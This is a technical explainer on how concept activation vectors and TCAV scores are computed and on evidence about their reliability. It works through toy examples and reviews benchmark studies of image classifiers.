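# Reliability failures of concept activation vectors

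## How TCAV turns a set of examples into a claim about a model

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction inside a neural network that represents a concept people can name, such as "striped" or "red". An analyst learns the direction from inputs that show the concept and other inputs that serve as a contrast. Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) then uses the direction to measure whether the concept matters when the network predicts a class such as "zebra". The result is a number between 0 and 1. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced both, and much later work on explaining networks through concepts builds on them.

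When TCAV was introduced, researchers usually explained image classifiers with saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a prediction. Each map covers one image and doesn't name what the marked pixels show, whereas TCAV measures how sensitive a model's predictions for a whole class are to a named concept. The concept need not be among the network's classes or training labels, and the network doesn't have to be retrained. Kim and colleagues found that two widely used classifiers were sensitive to red for fire engines and to stripes for zebras, as expected, but also that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron". They then applied the method to a model that grades diabetic eye disease.

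### From pictures to a direction

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and usually applies a simple non-linear function to the sums, such as replacing every negative number with zero. A layer's outputs for a given input are its activations. A layer with $m$ activations represents each picture as a point in an $m$-dimensional space, and in image networks $m$ can be many thousands. The last layer outputs one raw score per class, called a logit, and the network predicts the class with the largest logit.

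To use TCAV, the analyst picks a layer $l$ and treats the network as two functions. The first, $f_l(x)$, maps an input $x$ to its activations at that layer. The second, $h_{l,k}(a)$, maps activations $a$ at that layer to the logit of class $k$.

Suppose the concept $C$ is "striped" and the class $k$ is "zebra". The analyst first collects positive examples, which might be photographs of striped cloth, wallpaper and awnings, and negative examples, often just random photographs. Together they form the probe dataset. The analyst runs all of them through the network and records the activations at layer $l$. The next step is to fit a linear classifier to these points. A linear classifier multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold, which amounts to dividing the space with a flat boundary. With weights $v_{C,l}$ and offset $b$, the aim is

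$$a\cdot v_{C,l}+b>0 \ \text{ for positive examples}, \qquad a\cdot v_{C,l}+b\le 0 \ \text{ for negative examples,}$$

where the dot stands for multiplying two lists entry by entry and summing. The weight vector $v_{C,l}$ is perpendicular to the boundary and points to the side of the positive examples. That vector, usually scaled to length 1, is the CAV. In practice the separation is rarely clean: Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, put the typical accuracy of these classifiers at 80–95%.

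### From the direction to a score

Zebras come in only now. For each zebra picture the analyst computes the gradient of the zebra logit at layer $l$, the list of rates at which the logit rises as each activation increases. The dot product of the gradient with the CAV is the rate at which the logit rises when the activations move in the "striped" direction. This is the sensitivity score:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x)=\lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x)+\epsilon v_{C,l})-h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon}=\nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x))\cdot v_{C,l}$$

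A positive value means that a very small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra logit for this picture. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which the value is positive. For a class with $n$ pictures $x_1,\dots,x_n$,

$$\text{TCAV}_{C,k,l}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\,S_{C,k,l}(x_i)>0\,\big],$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the inequality holds and as 0 if it does not.

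Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, read a TCAV score near 1 as mostly positive influence, near 0.5 as neutral, and near 0 as mostly negative. They point out that the score does not reflect how large the sensitivities are, and that a sensitivity of exactly zero counts the same as a negative one.

An invented network with two activations at the chosen layer is enough to see a score arise. Let two striped pictures land at (3, 2) and (2, 3), and two random pictures at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The line $a_1+a_2=3$ separates them with equal room on both sides, and the vector perpendicular to it, scaled to length 1, is about (0.71, 0.71). Let the rest of the network compute the zebra logit as $3a_1-a_2^2$, so that its gradient is $(3,\,-2a_2)$. Four zebra pictures then give:

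| Zebra picture | Activations | Gradient | Sensitivity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0.5) | (3, −1) | 1.41 |
| 2 | (3, 1) | (3, −2) | 0.71 |
| 3 | (1, 0) | (3, 0) | 2.12 |
| 4 | (2, 2) | (3, −4) | −0.71 |

Three of the four are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75.

The squared term makes the gradient differ from picture to picture. If the logit were $3a_1-a_2$, all four gradients would be (3, −1) and the score would be 1. Similarly, in real networks, a single CAV can only score 0 or 1 at a layer followed only by linear operations, so Nicolson and colleagues leave such layers out.

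A score of 0.75 means little until it is compared with the scores of random CAVs. A classifier will find some direction between any two sets of pictures, including two random sets. Suppose a CAV fitted to random pictures points along (0.71, −0.71). All four zebras then have positive sensitivity, so this meaningless direction scores 1, well above "striped". Swapping the two random sets reverses the vector and gives a score of 0. Random CAVs therefore tend to average about 0.5, though single ones can score far from it. Kim and colleagues refit the concept's CAV many times, typically 500, with fresh random negatives each time, and keep a concept only if a t-test rejects a mean score of 0.5. Nicolson and colleagues test against the scores of random CAVs instead. At one layer, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed the test.

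Comparing one CAV with another calls for a measure of how far two directions agree. The standard one is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. A high value is less reassuring than it looks. Suppose a second batch of random negatives tilts the toy CAV by 15 degrees, to (0.5, 0.87). Its cosine similarity to the first CAV is 0.97. Picture 2's sensitivity nevertheless drops from 0.71 to −0.23, and the TCAV score falls from 0.75 to 0.5. Picture 2 is a borderline input, one whose sensitivity score is so near zero that a small change in the CAV flips its sign. With hundreds of zebras a single flip would hardly show, but a class may contain many borderline inputs.

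### What the analyst decides along the way

The formulas leave a lot open, and published work fills the gaps in different ways.

- Positive examples: how many, and from where. Kim and colleagues made do with 30 pictures per concept from an image search for one of their classes. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, give about 50 as the average for a concept in Broden, a much-used collection of labelled images.
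- Negative examples. Random pictures are the cheap option. One can also take pictures that an expert has marked as lacking the concept, or pictures of rival concepts, such as dotted and meshed textures for "striped".
- The classifier. The original code defaults to a linear support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest margin, and logistic regression is also common. Some analysts skip the fitting and subtract the mean activation of the negatives from that of the positives.
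- The layer. Kim and colleagues report every layer of one network and only the last three of another.
- The random draws: how many negatives go into each CAV, and how many CAVs to fit. Against the 500 runs in the original paper, Nicolson and colleagues use 30, and the example call on the code page of Kim and colleagues sets the number of random experiments to 2. Averaging the scores of several CAVs, each with its own random negatives, gives multi-run TCAV. Without it, Wenkmann and Garreau warn, an analyst may get 0.7 on one run and 0.5 on the next.
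- The significance test, including the baseline and the threshold.

Two careful people could differ on every line of this list and both report "the TCAV score of striped for zebra".

### Three things "reliable" can mean

In the plainest sense, a TCAV result is reliable if it repeats. Another analyst, or the same one with new random negatives, should get about the same score. This is the easiest property to check, since it takes only more runs. However, an analyst who fixes the random draws will get identical numbers every time, so it is easy to make a result look repeatable by accident.

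A score can be perfectly repeatable even when its vector is mislabelled. The classifier finds whatever separates the positives from the negatives, so if most of the striped pictures show clothing, the vector may respond to clothing. Nicolson and colleagues observe that naming a CAV after its examples assumes that the label describes the vector fully and accurately. In an early experiment, Kim and colleagues learned a CAV for "CEO" and ranked pictures of stripes by cosine similarity to it. The top three were all pinstripes, possibly because CEOs wear suits and ties. Such rankings can reveal biases in the examples, as Kim and colleagues suggested, but this result also means that a score labelled "CEO" may partly reflect sensitivity to clothing.

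The remaining sense concerns whether the model uses the concept, which even a stable, correctly named vector does not establish. A network encodes a concept if a classifier can recover it from the activations, and uses the concept if that information affects the output. Schnoor and colleagues take the accuracy of the classifier behind the CAV as the measure of encoding and the sensitivity scores as the measure of use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, explains that accuracy cannot also measure use because activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses.

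Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, produced such leftovers on purpose. They trained small language models of the day to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. A separate classifier could still tell past from present in the simplest model's representations with 82% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The figure was practically the same after training on an equal amount of ordinary data with mixed tenses. Much of the tense information came from the ready-made word vectors that the models started with, but the classifier's accuracy is still not evidence that the models used it.

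Image models show the same gap. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a skin-cancer classifier on pictures without microscope-lens artifacts, then tested it on pictures to which they had added one. The early layers encoded the lens because it was in the picture, but the last layers barely encoded it. Linear probes (classifiers fitted to activations, like the one behind a CAV) and two CAV-based scores still flagged it in those last layers. The probe's score also rose when the lens coincided more often with melanoma in the test pictures, although the model had not changed. A network can react to something it never met in training, so the lens's absence from the training pictures does not by itself show that it had no effect on the classifier.

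A gradient gives evidence about what a model uses that a probe's accuracy does not. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that removed features from the language model Gemma-2-9B and measured how many of its true/false answers flipped. Removing features that a truthfulness probe weighted heavily flipped 6% of answers, compared with 1% for random features. The figure rose to as much as 27% for features whose gradients showed that the output was also sensitive to them. TCAV's sensitivity score contains this kind of gradient, and Kim and colleagues accordingly present TCAV as a way to find out which signals a network uses. But the gradient describes only the effect of a tiny step along the vector, and the vector may represent something other than the intended concept, depending on the examples. If most of the striped pictures showed shirts,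 a high score for zebras may correctly measure the model's sensitivity to shirts rather than to stripes.

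## Testing concept scores against known answers

Analysts can't tell a wrong TCAV score from a right one by looking at it, because they run the method to learn which concepts a network relies on and have no independent figure to compare the score with. They can only judge whether the score is plausible, so they may accept a wrong score because they expected it, such as a high score for "striped" on zebras, or mistake a surprising one for a discovery. Kim and colleagues found a surprising score in a model that grades diabetic eye disease. For mild disease, TCAV gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with the next grade up. This made sense because the model often graded mild cases as moderate, and the doctor who advised the project said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight. The model may well have given them too much weight, but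 a faulty CAV could have produced the same score, and the explanation would have been just as convincing.

Researchers therefore build cases in which they know, or can measure, what the network uses, and check whether the concept scores agree.

### Controlling what the network can learn

The original TCAV paper contains one such case. Kim and colleagues took pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and captioned each with the name of its class or, with probability $p$, a random word such as "rabbit". They trained four networks, each at a different value of $p$. A network could classify the pictures by reading the caption, recognising the object, or some mixture of the two. To find out which, the researchers tested each network on pictures without captions. If its accuracy stayed high, it must have been using the object.

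They then fitted CAVs for the object, using pictures of each class, and for the caption, using captioned pictures with all the other pixels shuffled. The TCAV scores tracked the accuracies. For cabs, all four networks relied on the object more than on the caption, and the object's score was high throughout. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose with the noise level, and so did the object's score. Saliency maps were much worse at conveying the same facts. Fifty online workers looked at maps from two of the networks and rated how much the object and the caption mattered. They were right 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right.

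This evidence is encouraging but limited. It covers three classes and four networks, and Kim and colleagues show the agreement on a chart without quantifying it. The accuracy check is also crude, because it shows whether the object is enough to classify a cab, but not how much the caption contributed when both were present. For cabs, the network mostly ignored the captions even though they were always right in training, so the training data alone did not determine what the network would use.

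Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built a larger test of this kind, known as BIM or BAM. They cut ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, out of photographs and pasted them into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, making 1,000 pictures for every pairing. They trained one network to name the object in these 100,000 pictures and another to name the scene. The objects should affect the object network's accuracy far more than the scene network's, and they checked this by leaving the objects out. The object network's accuracy fell to 9.7%, about what guessing would give, while the scene network's rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. When they painted the scenes grey, the scene network's accuracy fell to 9.8% and the object network's stayed above 90%.

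The test is whether a method rates objects higher in the object network than in the scene network, and by how much. TCAV showed the largest difference of the methods tried, just ahead of GradCAM, a saliency method that uses a late layer of the network.

Yang and Kim also tried a graded version. They trained ten scene networks and varied how many of the ten scene classes had a dog in every picture. If only bamboo forests contain dogs, a dog gives the scene away; if every scene has one, it reveals nothing. The accuracies on bamboo forests, with and without the dog, were:

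| Scene classes containing a dog | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the dog (%) | 97 | 98 | 96 | 95 | 96 | 95 | 92 | 93 | 92 | 95 |
| Accuracy without the dog (%) | 78 | 77 | 81 | 75 | 78 | 81 | 93 | 93 | 93 | 93 |

TCAV's scores for "dog" correlated best with the loss of accuracy, again with GradCAM close behind. But removing the dog lowered accuracy by 14 to 21 points in the first six networks and by almost nothing in the other four, so a method that merely sorted the networks into these two groups would also correlate well.

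The result has other limits. The test compares only the difference between two networks' scores, so it misses errors that raise both scores equally. Scores of 0.9 and 0.5, for example, give the same difference as 0.6 and 0.2. Yang and Kim's two remaining measures work on single pictures and don't apply to TCAV. They also trained the dog CAV on scenes with a pasted dog against scenes with nothing pasted in, so the vector may partly represent "pasted object". Yang and Kim present the benchmark as an easy test. A method that fails it will probably fail on harder material, but passing doesn't guarantee that a method works on real photographs.

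### Comparing a picture with an edited copy

The tests with captions and pasted dogs give one known answer per network or class. In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) sought one for every picture by changing only one concept in it and taking the resulting change in the network's output as the true sensitivity. The answer therefore depends on how the trained network behaves, not on what its designers meant it to learn.

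Two datasets were built to test concept scores against known answers. The first contains small pictures of clothes with their surfaces replaced by textures: spirals on every T-shirt, zigzags on other shirts, and dots and stripes on everything else. A T-shirt's spirals could afterwards be blended 10% of the way towards zigzags to measure how much the prediction changed. The second contains slides of lymph-node tissue. The contrast of the cancerous slides was raised before training, so that contrast became a clue to cancer, and the contrast of test slides was later changed by 3%, which is almost invisible.

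Pfau and colleagues also proposed a replacement for TCAV's sensitivity score, the robust CAV. It takes a step of real length along the vector instead of using the gradient:

$$s(x)=p_k\big(f_l(x)+\alpha v\big)-p_k\big(f_l(x)\big)$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability that the network assigns to class $k$ given the activations, $v$ is the CAV scaled to length 1, and $\alpha$ is the step length, which they set to 10. Using a finite step instead of the gradient can change the score even in the toy network with zebra logit $3a_1-a_2^2$. This example uses the logit in place of the probability to keep the arithmetic short. Picture 2 is at (3, 1), where the gradient gives a sensitivity of 0.71. A step of length 2 along the "striped" CAV moves it to about (4.41, 2.41) and lowers its logit from 8 to 7.41. The sensitivity is therefore negative instead of positive, and the share of positive pictures falls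 from 0.75 to 0.5.

Pfau and colleagues counted how often each method ranked two pictures in the right order of sensitivity. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. On the tissue slides, the robust CAV ranked 92% of pairs correctly and TCAV 45%. On the clothing pictures, the robust CAV ranked 64% correctly and TCAV 53%.

TCAV's 45% comes from the earliest of four layers and was its worst result. On the other three it reached 68–70%, against 83–91% for the robust CAV. Pfau and colleagues attribute TCAV's errors to the gradient, arguing that a linear approximation is inaccurate even for edits this small. Their appendix makes that doubtful. At the layer where TCAV got 45%, a step of only 0.1 still ordered 81% of pairs correctly, and the average score grew in proportion to the step from 0.1 up to 10, as it would for a nearly linear function. The choice of output is a likelier explanation, at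 least in part. The robust CAV and the true answer both measure changes in probability, while TCAV as Kim and colleagues define it measures changes in the logit. A higher logit hardly changes the probability of a picture that the network already classifies with near certainty. Ordering single pictures badly is a real weakness, but it doesn't prove the class score wrong, since the class score depends only on the signs of the single-picture scores.

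Both methods did poorly on the clothes for a different reason. Pfau and colleagues measured how the activations changed when they edited each picture, and calculated how much of this change a single direction could reproduce. The share was 24–44% for the textures, depending on the layer, and 37–84% for contrast. When the activations change in a different direction for each picture, no single vector can represent the concept, and the robust CAV worked on only two layers of the clothes network.

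Pfau and colleagues had no measurements to check false alarms against, so they relied on common sense. They chose pairs of concepts and classes that should be unrelated in a standard photo classifier, colour for aprons and texture for great white sharks. TCAV's significance test found these pairs significant at every layer. But they acknowledge that nobody knows whether the classifier ignores colour when it identifies aprons.

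### Pictures made to order

Nicolson and colleagues object to pasting things into photographs because it is hard to establish how a concept relates to a class, or how similar two concepts are, in real scenes. Their alternative is Elements, a dataset of computer-drawn pictures. Each standard picture is 256 pixels wide and contains four objects. Each object has one of six colours, one of five shapes and one of three textures (solid, spotted or striped), and the researchers also control its size, brightness and position.

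Each class is a combination of two or three of these properties, such as "striped squares" or "spotted cyan triangles", and a picture belongs to every class for which it contains a matching object. A simpler version with three colours and four shapes has 69 classes. Because pictures contain several objects, a network can't detect a striped triangle by finding stripes in one place and a triangle in another. For the class "striped triangles", a correct method should give high scores to "striped" and "triangle" and low or insignificant scores to everything else. The researchers can also change the rules for generating pictures and classes, for instance by allowing only triangles to be red, or by making a class depend on which half of the picture an object is in. Drawing a picture takes 0.004 seconds, so they can make many versions of the dataset, which they have used to study correlated concepts,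 position and disagreement between layers.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, adapted another synthetic dataset, FunnyBirds, whose cartoon birds have interchangeable beaks, eyes, feet, tails and wings. In their version, a single part defines each of the ten classes. Four classes have a particular shape of yellow beak, and the other six have one of two wing shapes in red, green or blue. All other parts are random. Each class has 500 training and 100 test pictures. The defining part is the only valid clue to the class, so its TCAV score should be far from the neutral 0.5. Because the birds are drawn by computer, Pahde and colleagues can also swap the defining part for a random one and keep the rest of the bird. The difference in activations between the two pictures gives a true concept direction, against which they tested different ways of computing a CAV.

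### Must an accurate network use the intended concept?

Elements and FunnyBirds both assume that a network can classify accurately only by using the intended concepts, so an accurate network must be using them. Nicolson and colleagues state this assumption in a footnote, and Pahde and colleagues write that their networks must use the defining part. The assumption may be wrong, because networks often find solutions their designers did not foresee, as in the cab example.

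The argument is strong for standard Elements. Colour, shape and texture vary independently, there is a class for every combination, and the network reached 99.98% accuracy on pictures outside its training set. It is hard to think of a shortcut that would reach that accuracy without telling stripes from spots.

The known answer becomes less certain when the researchers plant a correlation. In one version of the dataset, only triangles are red. TCAV gives "red" a high score for "striped triangles", which Nicolson and colleagues call misleading because the network classified every striped triangle in the test set correctly. But a network that used red as extra evidence for a triangle would also make no mistakes on this data, and then the high score would be right. Testing the network on red squares could show whether it uses red this way, which accuracy on images with the same correlation can't.

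FunnyBirds leaves less doubt about which concepts the network uses, but a network could in principle learn nine of the ten defining parts and put every remaining bird in the tenth class. It is also unclear how extreme the correct score should be. Pahde and colleagues treat a score as better the further it lies from 0.5, but a network can depend on a beak even if moving the activations slightly further towards that beak doesn't raise the logit on every picture. The design therefore gives stronger grounds for expecting a score other than 0.5 than for expecting a score of exactly 1.

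The objection is reasonable, but it mostly applies to benchmarks that infer the answer from the design. Yang and Kim tested their benchmark by removing objects, and Pfau and colleagues measured the effect of each edit. Researchers could do the same with little effort in FunnyBirds, where the edited copies already exist, by checking whether the predicted class changes when the beak is swapped.

*Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) instead weights a late layer's feature maps by the CAV to map where the concept appears in the picture. Its metrics then check whether the concepts that a method rates as important are in the picture and whether the map puts them in the right region. These checks can expose a CAV that responds to the wrong thing, but they can't show that the model uses the concept, since a concept may be present, correctly located and irrelevant to the prediction.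 A high sensitivity to an absent concept also isn't necessarily an error, because TCAV's derivative describes how the model's output would change if slightly more of the concept were present.

### Randomisation checks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, also tested explanations without knowing the right answer. They destroyed what a network had learned and checked whether its explanations changed. In one check, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, either one layer at a time or cumulatively from the output layer downwards. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new pictures. An explanation that stays the same in either check cannot be describing anything the network learned.

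Plain gradient maps and GradCAM maps changed when layers had random weights, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map no matter how many layers were random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. Some other methods fell in between. Their maps still looked like the original bird, but the pattern of positive and negative values no longer had any correlation with the original.

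Passing these checks shows that an explanation depends on the weights or the labels, but not that it is correct for the trained network, since a wrong explanation can also change when they do. Failing is not conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of the weight check depends on the data. On images made for the test, each containing several objects, guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label and passed, as did the plain gradient.

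The 2018 checks covered only saliency maps. TCAV would pass the weight check almost automatically, because its sensitivity score is computed from the gradient, and randomizing the upper layers randomizes the gradient. If the layers above the CAV are close to linear, the new score will be near 0 or 1 rather than neutral, even though the network has learned nothing. Pfau and colleagues considered using untrained networks to count false alarms, but noted that the classifiers behind CAVs are often less accurate on untrained networks, so a low count might not carry over to trained ones.

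Permutation tests for CAVs shuffle the concept labels in the probe dataset and leave the network unchanged. The analyst fits many CAVs to the shuffled data, and the real CAV counts as significant only if few of them score as far from neutral as it does. This tests whether the score depends on the concept's examples, whereas the 2018 checks test whether it depends on the network's training. Neither shows whether the CAV represents the concept it is named after.

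### Signals the analyst has not thought of

Researchers know which concept to test in all these benchmarks because they planted it. In practice, the worrying case is a spurious clue that nobody has noticed. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined how well TCAV and other methods detect such clues in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Been Kim, who led the original TCAV paper, is a co-author, so the test is unlikely to have been hostile to TCAV.

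The researchers used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and gave the training pictures of one class a mark unrelated to the task: a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. To check whether a network had learned to rely on the mark, they added it to pictures that the network had placed in other classes and counted how many switched to the marked class. They called a network spurious if more than 85% switched, and normal if fewer than 10% switched for every class and all three marks.

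TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the analyst already suspected the mark and supplied it as a concept, but it was less effective for the blur. To imitate an analyst who suspected nothing, Adebayo and colleagues compared the explanations that spurious and normal networks gave for unmarked pictures. If these explanations look alike, the analyst has no sign of a problem. For TCAV, they tested statistically whether the two networks' concept rankings differed. None of the methods, including TCAV, could conclusively detect that a network relied on an unknown mark.

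A study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, gave a similar result. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, either alone or with explanations from one of three methods, and rated on a five-point scale whether they would recommend it for use. Only some had been told about possible spurious signals. TCAV was the only method that helped participants spot the faulty networks, and it helped only when they had been warned and the spurious signal was a visible mark.

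*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on unknown signals and argues that some may be effective. This is more plausible for a saliency map, which covers the whole image and might highlight a hospital tag that nobody had asked about. TCAV scores only the concepts on the analyst's list. If "hospital tag" isn't on it, the scores of the other concepts might at best look odd enough to prompt a search. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise TCAV users to name the suspected signal in advance and test it against the class it might indicate.

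## How the choice of concept examples changes the vector

To test a concept, an analyst needs pictures of it, and usually takes them from whatever labelled dataset is available. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) found in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* that the choice of dataset matters a great deal.

### One network, two collections

The experiment used a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and cornfields. The concept examples came from either ADE20k (19,733 pictures) or Pascal (10,103 pictures), both parts of the Broden dataset. For each of 32 concepts, one CAV was fitted to each collection at the network's second-to-last layer, with 20% of the pictures held out for testing.

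The classifiers did well on the test pictures. Given one picture with the concept and one without, a classifier should assign the higher value to the first, and the share of such pairs that it gets right is its AUC. Guessing gives 50%. But the two CAVs for the same concept hardly resembled each other:

| Concept | AUC on ADE20k (%) | AUC on Pascal (%) | Cosine similarity of the two CAVs |
|---|---|---|---|
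| Ceiling (most similar) | 96.6 | 93.0 | 0.267 |
| Person | 92.2 | 92.1 | 0.253 |
| Chair | 90.5 | 89.6 | 0.034 |
| Sofa | 95.9 | 91.2 | −0.009 |
| Rock (least similar) | 92.6 | 82.8 | −0.024 |
| Mean of all 32 | 92.0 | 88.1 | 0.087 |

An average cosine similarity of 0.087 means an angle of about 85 degrees. (The paper's text gives the average as 0.078, but that is the median of the 32 values.) The layer has 512 activations, and two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.04 of zero, so many of the pairs were not much more alike than random directions.

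Two nearly perpendicular directions can both find chairs because the evidence for a chair may be spread thinly over many activations, and a classifier needs only some of it. Imagine a layer in which each of the 512 activations is higher by an eighth of its standard deviation $\sigma$ when the picture shows a chair, with independent noise in each. A single activation is almost useless, with an AUC of 54%. Adding up 256 of them multiplies the difference by 256 but the noise only by 16, the square root of 256:

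$$\frac{256\times 0.125\,\sigma}{\sqrt{256}\,\sigma}=2$$

Suppose pictures with and without chairs differ by two standard deviations along each of two CAVs, which gives each CAV an AUC of 92%. One CAV could use only the first 256 activations and the other only the last 256, in which case their cosine similarity would be zero.

The two CAVs could still give opposite TCAV scores. If the bedroom logit rises with the first 256 activations and falls with the others, every bedroom has a positive sensitivity to the first CAV and a negative sensitivity to the second, so "chair" scores 1 with the first and 0 with the second. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared vectors, not TCAV scores, so they show that such contradictions are possible but not how common they are. Two CAVs fitted to separate halves of ADE20k would also differ somewhat, but the comparison doesn't include the angle between them, so it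 is unclear how much of the 85 degrees comes from the difference between the collections and how much from the limited number of pictures.

Two other explanation methods were just as unstable. The first names individual neurons after the concept that best matches where they are active. About half of the 123 neurons it named got very different names with ADE20k than with Pascal. One neuron, for example, was named a "pool table" detector with ADE20k and a "horse" detector with Pascal. The second method predicts the network's output from the concept labels. It explained hockey arenas by grandstands, goals, ice rinks and scoreboards with ADE20k, and by playthings and roads with Pascal.

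Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect the cause is what the collections contain. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's pictures but only 0.5% of ADE20k's. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show little besides a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room.

A concept's own base rate, the share of pictures that contain it, should not turn the vector much. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that a picture with activations $a$ shows concept $C$ are

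$$\log\frac{P(C\mid a)}{P(\text{not } C\mid a)}=\log\frac{p(a\mid C)}{p(a\mid \text{not } C)}+\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi},$$

where $\pi$ is the base rate. It enters only through the last term, which shifts the classifier's boundary without rotating it. (A rare concept does leave fewer positive examples, and so a noisier vector.) The base rates of everything else matter more, because they determine what accompanies the concept in the positive examples and what fills the negative ones, on which CAVs can also strongly depend, according to Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*. The figures for chairs fit this account. Chairs are about equally common in the two collections, at 16.7% and 13.5%, yet the two chair CAVs have a cosine similarity of only 0.034.

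### Concepts that are harder to recognise than the class

Explaining a "bathroom" prediction by the concept "toilet" suggests that the network detects the toilet and infers the bathroom from it. This is hard to believe if the network recognises bathrooms more reliably than toilets, so Ramaswamy and colleagues compared how well linear classifiers could learn concepts and classes. They used normalised average precision, which is higher when fewer false alarms are mixed in with the correct pictures near the top of a ranked list, and which adjusts for how common each concept is.

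The median score was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the 365 scenes. On a collection of bird photographs, it was 2.3% for the birds' attributes and 65.9% for their species. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, higher than all five concepts that a method related to TCAV ranked as most important for it: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%).

Such low figures are compatible with the high AUCs above. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of the pictures that contain a concept and 5% of those that don't. If only one picture in 365 contains the concept, there are about 18 false alarms for every 0.8 correct finds, so only about 4% of the pictures it flags contain the concept.

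Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. They regard this as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. I would treat failing this condition as a strong warning sign, but not as proof that the explanation is wrong.

A network might recognise a bathroom from faint evidence of toilets, tiles and taps, even if it cannot reliably detect any one of them alone. The comparison is also somewhat biased against the concepts, because some had little more than ten positive examples and because a toilet may fill only one corner of a picture while the bathroom fills all of it.

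When a concept is hard to recognise, a CAV's classifier may also learn whatever tends to accompany it. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how accurately such a classifier can still detect the concept. They fitted CAVs for 148 kinds of object. For each one, they collected pictures without the object that the classifier had mistaken for it, and used them as the positive examples for a second CAV. Although the second CAVs were trained without pictures of the object, they detected it with 74% accuracy, against 81% for the ordinary ones. The mean cosine similarity between the two CAVs was 0.62.

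### CAVs that miss their own concept

*Adversarial TCAV* (Soni, Shah and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a CAV can find new pictures of its concept. They fitted CAVs for "fins", "cat's tail" and "cat's fur" in three image networks and used them to retrieve pictures from a test set with 20 classes. The "fins" CAV was supposed to retrieve the pictures of two kinds of shark. In VGG16, it found an average of only 18.35% of them over 50 random seeds, ranging from 1% to 41% on single seeds.

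Their remedy changes every example slightly before recording its activations:

$$x'=x+\epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x h_k(x)\big)$$

Here $h_k$ is the network's output for the class $k$ that it predicts, and $\epsilon$ is a small step. The change makes the network more confident in its prediction, which tends to push the positive and negative examples apart. Averaging ten classifiers then makes the result more stable. Recall for fins rose to 76.83% in VGG16. It rose from 43.89% to 62.34% in ResNet18 and from 36.87% to 64.72% in AlexNet.

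The improvement may be weak evidence that the CAV represents fins better, because Soni and colleagues counted pictures of sharks whether or not a fin was visible. If the network classifies most of the fin examples as sharks, the change makes those examples more shark-like, and the CAV would retrieve more sharks without representing fins any better. The negative examples were also random numbers rather than photographs, so the low starting figure may not apply to CAVs fitted in the usual way.

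### Where the concept is in the picture

In a convolutional network, a layer's activations form a grid. Each position in the grid corresponds to a region of the picture and has one activation for each feature that the layer detects. A CAV normally has a separate weight for every feature at every position, so it can represent "stripes on the left" instead of "stripes". Nicolson and colleagues measure this with spatial norms. The spatial norm at row $h$ and column $w$ is the length of the part of the CAV that belongs to that position:

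$$s_{h,w}=\sqrt{\sum_{d} v_{h,w,d}^2},$$

where $d$ runs over the features. They fitted CAVs to computer-drawn pictures from Elements with the concept always on the left or always on the right, and to photographs with stripes only in the middle or only at the edges. The norms were high roughly where the concept had been and near zero elsewhere. When the concept could be anywhere, the norms were even, but this was an average over several CAVs, and single ones may still favour certain positions.

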